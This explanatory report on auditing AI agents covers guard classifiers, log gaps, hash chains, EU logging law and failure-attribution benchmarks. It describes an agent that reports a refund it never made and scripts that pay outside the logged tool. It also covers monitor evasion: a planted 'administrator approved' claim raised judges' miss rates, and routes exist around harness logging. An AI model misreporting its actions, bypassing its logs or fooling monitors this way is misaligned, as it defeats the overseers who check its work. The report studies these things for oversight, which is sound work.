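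StepGuard, a later guard by Zheng and colleagues, was trained on matched runs that are identical up to one step, where the agent either takes the unsafe action, refuses it or finds a safe alternative. The guard therefore can't use the earlier text alone to tell these outcomes apart. On calls from AgentDojo, its accuracy was 95.7%, against 93.9% for GPT-5.4. On calls from AgentHarm, which often pairs harmful and harmless tasks that use the same tools, accuracy was only 73.8% for StepGuard and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. NEXUS, which looked only at the tools in AgentHarm, was correct in 50.8% of the cases it flagged, about the same as guessing. In live tests, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% on average, and the task completion rate fell by 2.8 percentage points.

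According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, such a classifier has checked each tool call by default for most subscribers to the company's coding agent since August 2026. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's earlier tests. The classifier's first stage raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 real calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond the user's wishes. With the full pipeline, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%.

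A separate stress test found far more errors. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, from besthub.dev, reports that in a test of 253 actions, the system missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 19.8% of the permitted ones. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because error rates depend on the cases tested and this test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

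Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, and their AUCs ranged from 66% to 86%. AUC is a poor guide to how a judge would work in practice. With one judge, a threshold meant to keep misses to 10% blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. Ray therefore wants reports on guards to state the miss and wrongful-block rates at the threshold in use, and the population on which they were measured.

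Ray also added a short claim that an administrator had given prior approval to the text that judges read. For eight of the 11 judges, the share of harmful instructions they missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. The customer's sentence about a manager is the same kind of claim. If the shop used a judge to score the order with its notes, that sentence could mislead the judge, as it may have misled the agent.

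### Choosing which runs to read

The shop's scorer leaves about 9,457 runs unflagged, five of them harmful. A reviewer who reads 300 of these at random will probably find no harmful ones. That result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a harm rate of up to about 1%, or some 95 missed runs. Random sampling can therefore reveal that a scorer misses many harmful runs, but it is a slow way to find a few.

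Reviewers can use tags to narrow the search. Suppose 400 unflagged runs combine an unverified approval with an irreversible action, and four of the five harmful runs are among them. A reviewer who read those 400 would find all four, while 400 runs chosen at random would contain 0.2 harmful ones on average. The 480-dollar refund, which scored too low for a flag, would be in this group. The shop should still sample the remaining runs at random, because they may contain a kind of harm that no tag describes. Reviewers can also use tags to order the flagged runs, so that they read an irreversible payment before a five-dollar voucher.

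### Is a score just another opaque opinion?

An auditor who can't tell why the model answered "eligible" may gain little from a second model that returns a score of 0.20. Agreement between two scorers is also weak reassurance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a model judge with a formal check of whether an agent's answers were grounded in its trace. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, and two unrelated scorers with those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09.

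The shop can test a score without understanding it by counting how often claims with that score go wrong. It can test human reviewers the same way, and they don't always do better. Hyrax.dev reports that in Anthropic's data, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 937. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

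Designers can also make part of the scoring checkable. In the method used by He and colleagues, a model only fills in fixed fields about each step, such as whether the step widened the task, and ordinary arithmetic turns those fields into scores. A reviewer can see which step raised the risk and recompute the scores from the fields, though the field entries are still a model's judgement.

The shop can test scores against outcomes only for claims whose outcomes it learns. It learns them slowly, and mostly for claims that somebody investigated. If employees refuse nearly every claim above 0.30, the shop will rarely find out which of those customers were honest. Even a long record of accurate scores would not explain why this claim received 0.20.

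## Gaps, tampering and legal duties in record-keeping

Replays, risk scores and tags are all based on the log, so they can't account for anything it leaves out. A harness can log only what passes through it, and an agent may have ways to act that bypass the harness.

Suppose the refund agent could run code, and one of its scripts sent three payment requests. The log might contain only one entry, "run_script". A saved copy of the script would show what it could do, but not what it did with that day's data. When the agent calls another company's service, the log records only the request and the reply, as it does when the agent calls its sub-agent. If the agent saves a note in a file that the harness doesn't track, a later run may act on the note, but that run's log won't show who wrote it or why.

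### Comparing three records

The agent, the harness and the system that receives a request can each keep a record of it. The agent's account is the weakest, as with declared links. The harness's log covers every request that goes through the harness. The log of the receiving system, such as a payment system, also covers requests that bypass the harness, but it doesn't show why the agent sent them.

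A shop can find missing steps by matching the three records. In these four invented cases, the agent told each customer that it had paid the refund.

| Harness log | Payment system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 480 dollars, key R-2207-5, accepted | 480 dollars, key R-2207-5 | the agent paid as logged |
| no payment call | no payment | the agent reported a refund it never made |
| a script ran | 60 dollars, no request key | the script paid without using the refund tool |
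| 112 dollars, key R-2219-5, result unknown | no payment | the request got lost on the way |

The shop could not find the 60-dollar payment from the harness log alone. An employee might have made it by hand, so the shop would still have to check the script. It could prevent payments outside the refund tool by giving the payment system's password only to that tool.

Matching works less well for actions that change nothing. If a script copied the customer list, the database would record this only if it logged reads as well as changes. The receiving system may also belong to a company that won't share its logs.

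There is no standard way to measure how complete a log is. Wang and colleagues would define completeness as the fraction of a run's events and links that the trace contains, but the missing ones can't be counted from the trace because they were never recorded. They suggest test runs in which a reference harness records everything, so that researchers can score another system's log against that record.

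Records of a real incident can have large gaps. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the developer Brian Kuan on an autonomous agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, the company reported that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved. An intruder has no reason to keep good logs for its victim, so most of the evidence has to come from the victim's own systems.

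### Recording every transfer of state

The audit design by Shah and Kathrotia tries to close the gaps inside the harness. They divide what an agent works with into four stores:

- **Working context:** the prompt, together with the model server's cached results of processing it.
- **Session history:** the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- **Persistent memory:** what the agent keeps from one run to the next.
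- **Environment:** whatever the agent acts on, such as files, web pages or a payment system.

The harness keeps approvals and the audit log in a separate place that the agent cannot modify. It writes a record whenever any of eight kinds of transfer occurs.

| Transfer | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| observation | a tool result or web page enters the prompt | the text contains hidden instructions |
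| context assembly | rules, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | no code enforces the rules |
| compaction | a summary replaces older parts of the prompt | the summary omits a user's instruction |
| memory write | the agent saves something for later runs | nobody has checked it |
| consolidation | the harness merges saved memories | a claim loses its source |
| action | the agent changes something outside | the action exceeds its permission |
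| rollback | the harness restores an earlier state | the server keeps text from the abandoned branch |
| delegation | a sub-agent receives a task | the sub-agent passes on an error |

An ordinary log of model calls and tool calls can miss compaction and consolidation, although both can do serious damage. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In another, consolidation dropped the limits on a claim's source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

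If the refund agent had a memory, it might save "the customer wrote that a manager had approved the refund". After consolidation, this could become "a manager approved the refund", and the next run would read it as a fact. A record of the merge would let a reviewer trace the sentence back to the customer. In the cited tests, storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions caused by the lost sources.

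In the trial where their full record caught 98.3% of the faulty runs, Shah and Kathrotia planted six kinds of fault, 20 times each. Checks that need no model, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary, caught 110 of the 120. The ten misses were all summaries that had lost a user's constraint but kept every identifier. Adding model-based checks raised the total to 118. Without the comparisons of text before and after each rewrite, the record led to the original faulty step in 83.3% of the faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

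Writing the record took a median of 82 microseconds for compaction and at most 22 for the other transfers. The checks run by a model take much longer.

An attacker could still steer the agent onto a route that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events. Shah and Kathrotia exclude the case of an operator who can rewrite the log. In a refund dispute, the operator is the shop, and the customer may not want to trust its log.

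### Hash chains

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each record stores the previous record's hash, and its own hash covers both that value and the record's content.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy version works the same way. Represent each record by a number, multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number, and take the remainder after dividing by 997:

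hash = (31 × previous hash + number) mod 997.

Three records from the refund run then give this chain, starting from a previous hash of 0.

| Record | Number | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: risk score 0.20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2: answer "eligible" | 1 | 20 | 621 |
| 3: payment of 480 dollars | 480 | 621 | 788 |

Suppose an employee later changes the risk score to 0.02 to make the payment look safer:

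1. The number in record 1 is now 2, so its hash should be 2. The stored hash is still 20, and a check finds the mismatch.
2. The employee changes the stored hash to 2. Record 2 still has 20 as its previous hash, so the check now fails there.
3. The employee corrects that too, and record 2's own hash becomes 31 × 2 + 1 = 63.
4. Record 3 then needs 63 as its previous hash. Its own hash becomes (31 × 63 + 480) mod 997 = 439.

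The chain is consistent again, so checking the file alone won't reveal the change. But anyone who kept a copy of the original last hash, 788, can see that it is now 439. The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so the employee could try different false entries until the chain ended in 788 again. SHA-256, a widely used real hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes such a search infeasible.

halo-record, Kuan's open-source package, builds such a chain from an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It first puts each record into a standard form, because the same data with its fields in a different order would give a different hash. It then computes the SHA-256 hash of the record, including the previous hash, which for the first record is 64 zeros. Checking the chain requires no password, so a customer can do it without the shop's help. But building a chain requires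 no password either, so the shop could delete a bad day and recompute everything after it. A digital signature would stop an outsider from doing this, but not a shop that held the signing key.

The package's remedy is a witness, someone outside the shop's control who regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the witness had stored "3 records, 788" at 10:05, the shop could no longer change those three records unnoticed. It could still change any record written after 10:05 until the witness stored the next hash.

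A witness can reveal that a record has disappeared since the last stored hash, but not that the harness failed to write a record. The package's documentation therefore goes too far when it says that a witness proves completeness. The package can also import records from other monitoring tools, and gaps in those records carry over into the chain.

A chain also doesn't make an entry true. It preserves the risk score of 0.20 even if the scorer was wrong, and it would preserve the customer's sentence about the manager even if no manager had agreed. For the 480-dollar refund, a chain would mainly show whether the shop had altered the evidence after the complaint.

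Few agent systems seem to offer even this much. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions of the systems they reviewed do not establish that traces are protected against later changes, though some systems may have protection that their descriptions omit. Shah and Kathrotia cite two newer systems that chain their records, but both focus on tool calls, and neither records compaction or consolidation, as described. Kuan told Zorz that halo-record's users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

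*The Agent Record* (2026) states that no deployed standard lets an outsider check an agent's claimed history without trusting the agent's operator or platform. It proposes a common format in which witnesses countersign each agent's log.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates the logs of "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as rating people's credit or screening job applicants, and certain products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

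The logging rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems.

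Providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions already subject to internal governance rules under EU financial law must keep these logs with the documentation that law requires. For example, a bank that used an agent to rate loan applicants would have to file the agent's logs with those records.

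The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

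*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the logging duties but not the right to an explanation.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| make automatic logging possible | provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| keep logs for at least six months | provider and deployer | the same dates |
| explain a decision to the person affected | deployer | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III uses |

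The right to an explanation applies from the Act's general starting date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows unchanged in the amended text. It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules. High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

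None of these articles requires a log to contain the reasons for a decision or to be protected against tampering. A deployer could record every event, keep the log for six months, and still be unable to find out what influenced the model. The right to an explanation comes closest to requiring reasons, but it doesn't specify how the deployer must establish them. If a model's output lists low income as the reason for a refusal, a bank might tell the applicant that low income was the main element of the decision without testing whether it had affected the output.

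The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, the right to explanation is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

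The amending regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies in a set of codes that show which kinds of AI system an assessment body may certify. This code adds no duty to log an agent's steps. A more practical change lets the EU's AI Office order the operators of systems it supervises to explain those systems and to keep the data the office needs to assess compliance.

Shah and Kathrotia cite another official scheme, a national identity system in China that links each agent to a verified legal owner. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the link, so an investigator can identify the owner only by compelling both to disclose their parts. The system helps establish who is answerable for an agent, but not why the agent acted.

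One duty may already apply to the refund agent if the shop operates in the EU. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that providers of systems that interact directly with people must now notify them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty does not require providers to keep logs.

### Full prompts and personal data

An auditor of the refund run wants the complete prompt, including whatever the customer wrote, but data protection law generally requires the shop to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

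Redaction removes personal details before the harness stores the text. halo-record hashes the arguments of each action and keeps only a summary, redacted using patterns that match common formats of secrets and personal data. These patterns work well for card numbers and email addresses, but they would probably miss a far more sensitive sentence such as "I couldn't return it sooner because of my chemotherapy".

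Redaction can also remove the evidence. A summary that left out the order notes would hide the sentence about the manager. Even replacing a name with "[customer]" changes the prompt, so a replay would no longer give the model exactly the input it originally received.

Hashing a value doesn't always hide it either. The refund concerned order 5531, and there are only 10,000 four-digit numbers, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which also depend on a secret key, for fixed identifiers such as rule and cache IDs. Keyed hashes would also protect an order number as long as the key stayed secret.

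If the shop stores the full text of a prompt separately and puts only its hash in the step record, it can later delete the text and the hash chain will still pass its check. Deleting the prompt would break the chain if the chain included the whole text. After the deletion, nobody will be able to read what the model received.

Separate storage also lets the shop limit access by task. A reviewer checking whether the guard worked needs only the answer, the score and the threshold. Someone investigating why the model answered "eligible" needs the prompt. The shop can require people to give a reason before opening the prompt, and it can log each access.

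Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. If the shop kept prompts for only six months, it would delete the one from 2 June 2026 at the start of December, and the text would be gone if a dispute began in January. Keeping every prompt for years would solve this, but the shop would then unnecessarily hold the prompts of thousands of customers whose refunds nobody will ever question. A better rule would be to delete most prompts on schedule and keep those from runs that are under dispute or review.

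An agent's memory makes it harder to delete records. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any part of a transcript that has entered persistent memory for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody could trace the memory to its source. A customer's sentence could then stay in the records for years. The shop could avoid this by deleting the memory together with its source, but the agent would lose whatever was useful in it.

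Records of agents that work through a screen need much more storage than records of agents that work with text. A thousand screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and a hash cannot replace an image that a reviewer needs to see. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing only the relevant parts of the screen or the changes between images, and removing personal details before archiving the images. Cropping has the same drawback as redacting a prompt, since the discarded part may contain the text that misled the agent.

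## Finding the faulty step and explaining a run to people

Suppose an accountant questions the 480-dollar refund and a reviewer has to find out what went wrong. A fault often begins several steps before anyone can see its effects, so the reviewer may need to look further back than the payment.

### From complaint to finding

Suppose the shop's policy allows a refund for damage within 30 days of delivery, or later if a manager approves. The review could go like this:

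1. The reviewer rebuilds the path. The claim number leads her to run R-2207, which went through intake, lookup_order, assess_risk, decide and issue_refund. The payment system has one matching payment, so the shop paid only once.
2. She compares the path with version 14 of the graph, which was in force that day. The graph permits every move, and the recorded values satisfy the guard.
3. She checks each step in order against the rules and the evidence. The agent fetched the right order, and the scorer reproduces the risk score of 0.20. But the order shows delivery on 16 April, 47 days before the run, and the approval record is empty. The answer "eligible" in step 4 is the first result that breaks the policy.
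4. She tests that step by replay, which shows that the customer's sentence about the manager strongly affected the answer.
5. She asks the managers, who all deny approving the refund, and writes her report.

The report should give the basis for each finding, so that readers can tell a logged fact from a judgment.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| the harness paid because the guard held | log |
| the claim was 17 days late and had no approval on record | order, policy and approval record |
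| no manager had approved the refund | the managers' statements |
| the customer's sentence probably changed the answer | replay |
| why the sentence affected the model | not established |

The fault began in step 4 and became visible in step 5. The best repair may be to add a node that looks up approvals in the shop's own records, which would stop similar claims more reliably than rewording the prompt.

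If the reviewer had found a forbidden move in the path, she would have suspected the harness or checked whether she had the wrong version of the graph. The test in step 4 of the review matters because the first departure from the rules can be harmless. An agent might misspell a name in a search, notice the mistake and search again, and then fail for another reason.

### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set out to automate the search for the faulty step. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Correcting a mistake at step t, and adjusting the later steps to match, gives a new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

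Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the faulty step. In the refund run, this is the answer "eligible". Blocking the payment would also have prevented the loss, but the harness made no mistake at that step.

Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on questions that need web searches, files or calculations. An algorithm assembled the systems behind 126 of the runs, whose logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, on the labels, which are their judgments of what a correction would have changed. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

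Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having GPT-4o find the decisive mistake. The table shows how often each method found the right agent and the right step, with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the question. The figures are averages over both kinds of system.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
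| repeatedly choose the half of the log with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best initial method named the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases, barely better than guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found it. They were more useful for finding patterns across many failures, and all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one behind most of Magentic-One's failures. That result could help a developer decide which agent to improve, but a reviewer examining one disputed refund could not rely on it.

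### TRAIL

The task in Who&When is to find one faulty step per run, while in the dataset *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) it is to find every error. *TRAIL* contains 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry format. Of these, 117 come from agents answering research questions from the GAIA test set, and 31 from an agent fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. Annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, taking 30 to 40 minutes per trace. They labelled each error with its location, which is one of 1,987 spans, and a category, such as a wrong choice of tool or a made-up tool result.

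About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or failures to follow instructions. The researchers deliberately provoked some of these by adding limits on output length to the bug-fixing agent's prompt. Failed calls to outside services were rare, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that agents often can't recover from them.

The main measure, joint accuracy, requires both the right span and the right category. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. The length of the traces was part of the difficulty. The average SWE-bench trace had over 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process these traces.

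### How far automation had come by late 2026

Scores on both datasets rose substantially in 2026. The table shows joint accuracy for TRAIL and, for Who&When, the share of faulty steps found without access to the correct answer.

| Test | Best of the first results | High result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated systems | 16.6% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted system | 8.8% | 29.3% |
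| TRAIL, GAIA | 18.3% | 44% |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench | 5.0% | 10% |

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the 55.2%. Most of that gain came from better models. Claude Opus 5 found 46.4% of the steps just by reading the raw log in one go, while GPT-4o had found 13.5%.

Progress on the hand-crafted system seems to have stalled. Bakish and colleagues' method found 17 of the 58 faulty steps (29.3%), the same number as two earlier methods. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same percentage for a small model trained together with its harness.

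Scores also depend heavily on the test. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max found 12.1% of the faulty steps on the hand-crafted system but 72.4% on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. A step's position can hint at whether it is the labelled one, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports accuracy as a gain over guessing from position alone. It also cites studies that question whether labelling a single step makes sense for many failures.

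The TRAIL results come from Sauron, a system that Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues tested with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026). They used their own method of matching locations, so the fairest comparison is with TRAIL's original judging method, which scored 22% and 4% when they reran it with the same model. Sauron's joint accuracy is the share of annotated errors it recovered, so false alarms don't lower it, and a system that reported every possible error would score perfectly. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) uses "joint accuracy" for the share of reported errors that are correct, on which the same system would score very poorly.

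An estimate that is close to the faulty step can still help a person find it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that came within five steps of the critical step in 72.8% of runs. This narrows the search to 11 steps, which helps in a 200-step run but not in a five-step refund run.

Test sets can also be cleaner than real logs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) started from 2,790 runs, of which 1,890 contained at least one error, and kept 1,000 for its test. It excluded runs with missing records, incomplete tool outputs or errors that nobody could verify, but a reviewer settling a complaint has to work with such runs too. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogued tests the whole chain from sources to final action.

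### Tracing a failure back through a graph

Bakish and colleagues have models build a graph from the log and then search it for the origin of the failure:

1. A model reads parts of the log and groups the steps into nodes. For each node it notes, among other things, what the agent received and produced.
2. It draws an edge between two nodes only if the later one reused something from the earlier one in a way connected with the failure. The edge states what the later node took over and how it went wrong.
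3. Ordinary code checks that the graph has no cycles and has one start and one end. A model compares it with the log and corrects errors, for up to three rounds.
4. Another model starts at a suspicious node and follows the edges backwards. It shifts the blame to an earlier node only if the log confirms the error that the edge describes, and stops when no edge explains the failure.

For the refund, the search might start at the payment and move back to "decide". Another edge might lead to lookup_order, with a note that the model mistook the customer's sentence for an approval. The log wouldn't confirm that note, because the model gave damage as its reason, so the search would still correctly identify "decide" as the faulty step. But it would miss the effect of the customer's sentence, which only a replay reveals. The edges are still inferences, even after the models check them carefully.

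With Opus 5, the full method found 69 of 125 faulty steps, compared with 58 from the raw log. Structuring the log helped weaker models far more. When Bakish and colleagues only grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding or removing evidence, the share of faulty steps that Claude Sonnet 4 found rose from 20.6% to 48.4%.

Z. G. Wang's AgentTrace likewise reconstructs causal graphs from logs to find the root causes of failures, according to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026).

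### Checking a run against written criteria

A reviewer who knows what a good run requires can instead check the run against a list of those requirements. AgentPex, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, does this for company procedures. According to Vineis and colleagues, it uses a model to judge whether runs meet safety and formatting requirements.

Sauron works from a list of criteria too, but it doesn't accept a model's verdict without evidence. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track a month's spending and update a savings report, and the assistant replies only that it has done so. One criterion is that the total for Amazon purchases in the report matches the account data. Sauron checks it as follows:

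1. An investigating model searches the saved report and the trace with short queries, so it never has to read the whole trace. It finds a total of $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each figure as a claim, together with the place where it found it.
3. A separate check retrieves that place and compares it with the claim. Code checks exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage checks interpretations.
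4. The investigating model proposes the verdict "unmet". Another check accepts this only if the verified claims support it.
5. Sauron stores the verdict with a receipt that lists the evidence.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, for 100 runs of a personal assistant. They measured its agreement with those judgments using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Sauron scored 0.96, and the best rival, which inspected the final state but not the trace, scored 0.92. The gap was wider on criteria about how the agent had worked, where Sauron scored 0.97 and the rival 0.90. In a second test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones. The same rival did worse even with the full trace in its prompt, catching 74% and wrongly flagging 7%.

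Sauron's judgments differed from the human judgments in 65 cases. All but three of these differences were about how to read the criterion, and Sauron's reading was usually stricter. The criterion's wording would matter just as much for the refund. "The order contains a manager's approval" might pass because the customer's sentence is in the order notes, but "the shop's approval record contains an approval for this claim" would fail, and the receipt would point to the empty record.

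### Learning a state machine from past runs

Many agents run in a free loop, so a reviewer has no designed graph to compare with the path. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build one from past runs:

1. Code turns each message into a symbol for an activity, such as the name of the tool that the agent called.
2. It arranges the sequences of symbols in a tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ.
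3. It merges all points in the tree that follow the same activity. The result has one state per activity, plus a start state.
4. It deletes any move that occurred only once in all the runs, unless that move is the only way out of its state.

In the run "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, so the machine contains a loop between searching and editing.

Cho and colleagues built state machines for twelve public datasets, including coding, web browsing and customer service. The machines had 7 to 43 states and took less than a second to build. New runs almost always followed moves the machines had learned. The machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled.

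A run can stand out by making a move that the machine lacks or by making several rare ones. To measure rarity, Cho and colleagues count how often each activity a followed state q, and estimate

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (N(q) + |A|),

where C(q, a) is that count, N(q) is the total for all activities after q, and |A| is the number of activities. The added 1 keeps an unseen move from having a probability of zero. The surprise of a move is −log₂ P, in bits.

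Suppose a refund agent in a free loop has six possible activities. In 1,000 past cases, it followed an order lookup with a risk assessment 980 times, with another lookup 20 times, and never with a payment. Paying right after the lookup then has a probability of 1/1,006 and a surprise of about 10 bits, while assessing the risk has a surprise of 0.04 bits. A reviewer could look first at the runs with the most surprising moves.

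The share of a run's steps that followed the learned moves was almost useless for predicting whether the run would fail, with an AUC of about 0.50, the same as guessing. A classifier that also used the surprise values and details such as the error rate in each state did much better, with an AUC of 0.80 for a coding agent and 0.94 for customer service at a telephone company.

Cho and colleagues also built a simple monitor that looks for repetitive runs while they are in progress. On the coding agent it reached an F1 of 0.904, after 32% of the run on average. But 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

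How common a path is does not show whether it is right. An agent may need an unusual path when a customer has a problem that no earlier customer had. The coding agent failed in most of its runs, so the common paths in its machine mostly lead to failure. The faulty 480-dollar refund took the most common path in the graph, so a learned machine would not flag it.

The machine can even accept a sequence that nobody has seen, because each state stores only the last activity. Suppose that in some runs the agent looks up the order, messages the customer and then assesses the risk, while in others it assesses the risk, messages the customer and then decides. The learned machine would also accept a run in which the agent looks up the order, messages the customer and then decides without assessing the risk. A rule that requires a risk assessment before every decision would catch this, but someone has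 to write it.

### Turning a trace into an explanation

The customer or the accountant may want to know what the agent did without reading the trace. Vineis and colleagues produce such explanations in two stages, first a structured report and then a short text:

1. Software converts the trace to a standard form that separates what the agent sent to a tool from what came back.
2. A model splits the goal into requirements that can each be checked alone.
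3. For each step, a model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled and what evidence the trace contains for them. Every proposal has to point to an item in the trace. Evidence is internal if it comes from the agent's own text or tool inputs, and external if it comes from its surroundings, such as a tool's output.
4. Ordinary code discards proposals with missing or unsuitable pointers and gives each requirement one of eight labels.
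5. A model, the "constrained narrator", writes the explanation from the report and may refer only to items in it.

The labels compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence.

| Agent treats the requirement as settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | fully grounded |
| yes | yes | no | self grounded |
| yes | no | yes | externally grounded |
| no | no | no | genuine gap |
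| yes | no | no | ungrounded |
| no | yes | no | missed internal evidence |
| no | no | yes | missed external evidence |
| no | yes | yes | missed recognition |

The first four labels mean that behaviour and evidence agree, and the last four mark a mismatch. The requirement "a manager approved the late refund" would probably be labelled "externally grounded", because the agent went on to pay and the order notes, which are a tool's output, contain a statement that a manager had approved. The report would therefore show no mismatch. Vineis and colleagues don't claim to judge whether the agent's answer was correct. Catching this fault would also require information about who wrote the notes.

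They applied the method to 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. A person built the same kind of report by hand for 32 of these traces. The score is the share of requirements, counted at every step, that the automatic report got entirely right, so a single wrong pointer makes an entry count as an error.

| Traces | Number | Full method | Direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent that alternates between reasoning and acting | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
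| agent that plans first | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |
| all | 32 | 0.816 | 0.061 |

With direct prompting, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had to fill in the whole report at once. One attempt failed, so the direct-prompting scores cover 31 traces. The large gap shows that the model couldn't complete such a demanding report in one go, but it may have understood more of the run than its score of 0.061 reflects. A stronger model might also do better. The weaker result on TRAIL weakens the claim that the method works with any agent, though that result comes from eight traces whose scores varied widely. These traces mostly contain the agent's own reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools, which may have made external evidence harder to find.

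People also rated the finished explanations, giving a positive overall rating to 97% of those from the full method but only 31% of those the model wrote directly from the trace (22% in the smaller group that a model judge also rated). The raters considered 73% of the direct explanations complete enough but flatly rejected 46% as unfaithful to the trace, so a fluent summary can seem complete and still mislead readers.

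The model judge was a poor substitute for these raters. It approved 83% of the direct explanations overall. Across all methods, it flagged only 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated negatively. It did better when it compared explanations with the structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful to the trace.

The sample is small, with 32 traces from 12 questions. Only one person annotated each trace, so the study can't show how often two annotators would have agreed. The results also cover only faithfulness to the trace, meaning whether an explanation matches what the harness logged. An explanation could score perfectly and still be wrong about what produced the model's answer.

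### Do traces and graphs help human reviewers?

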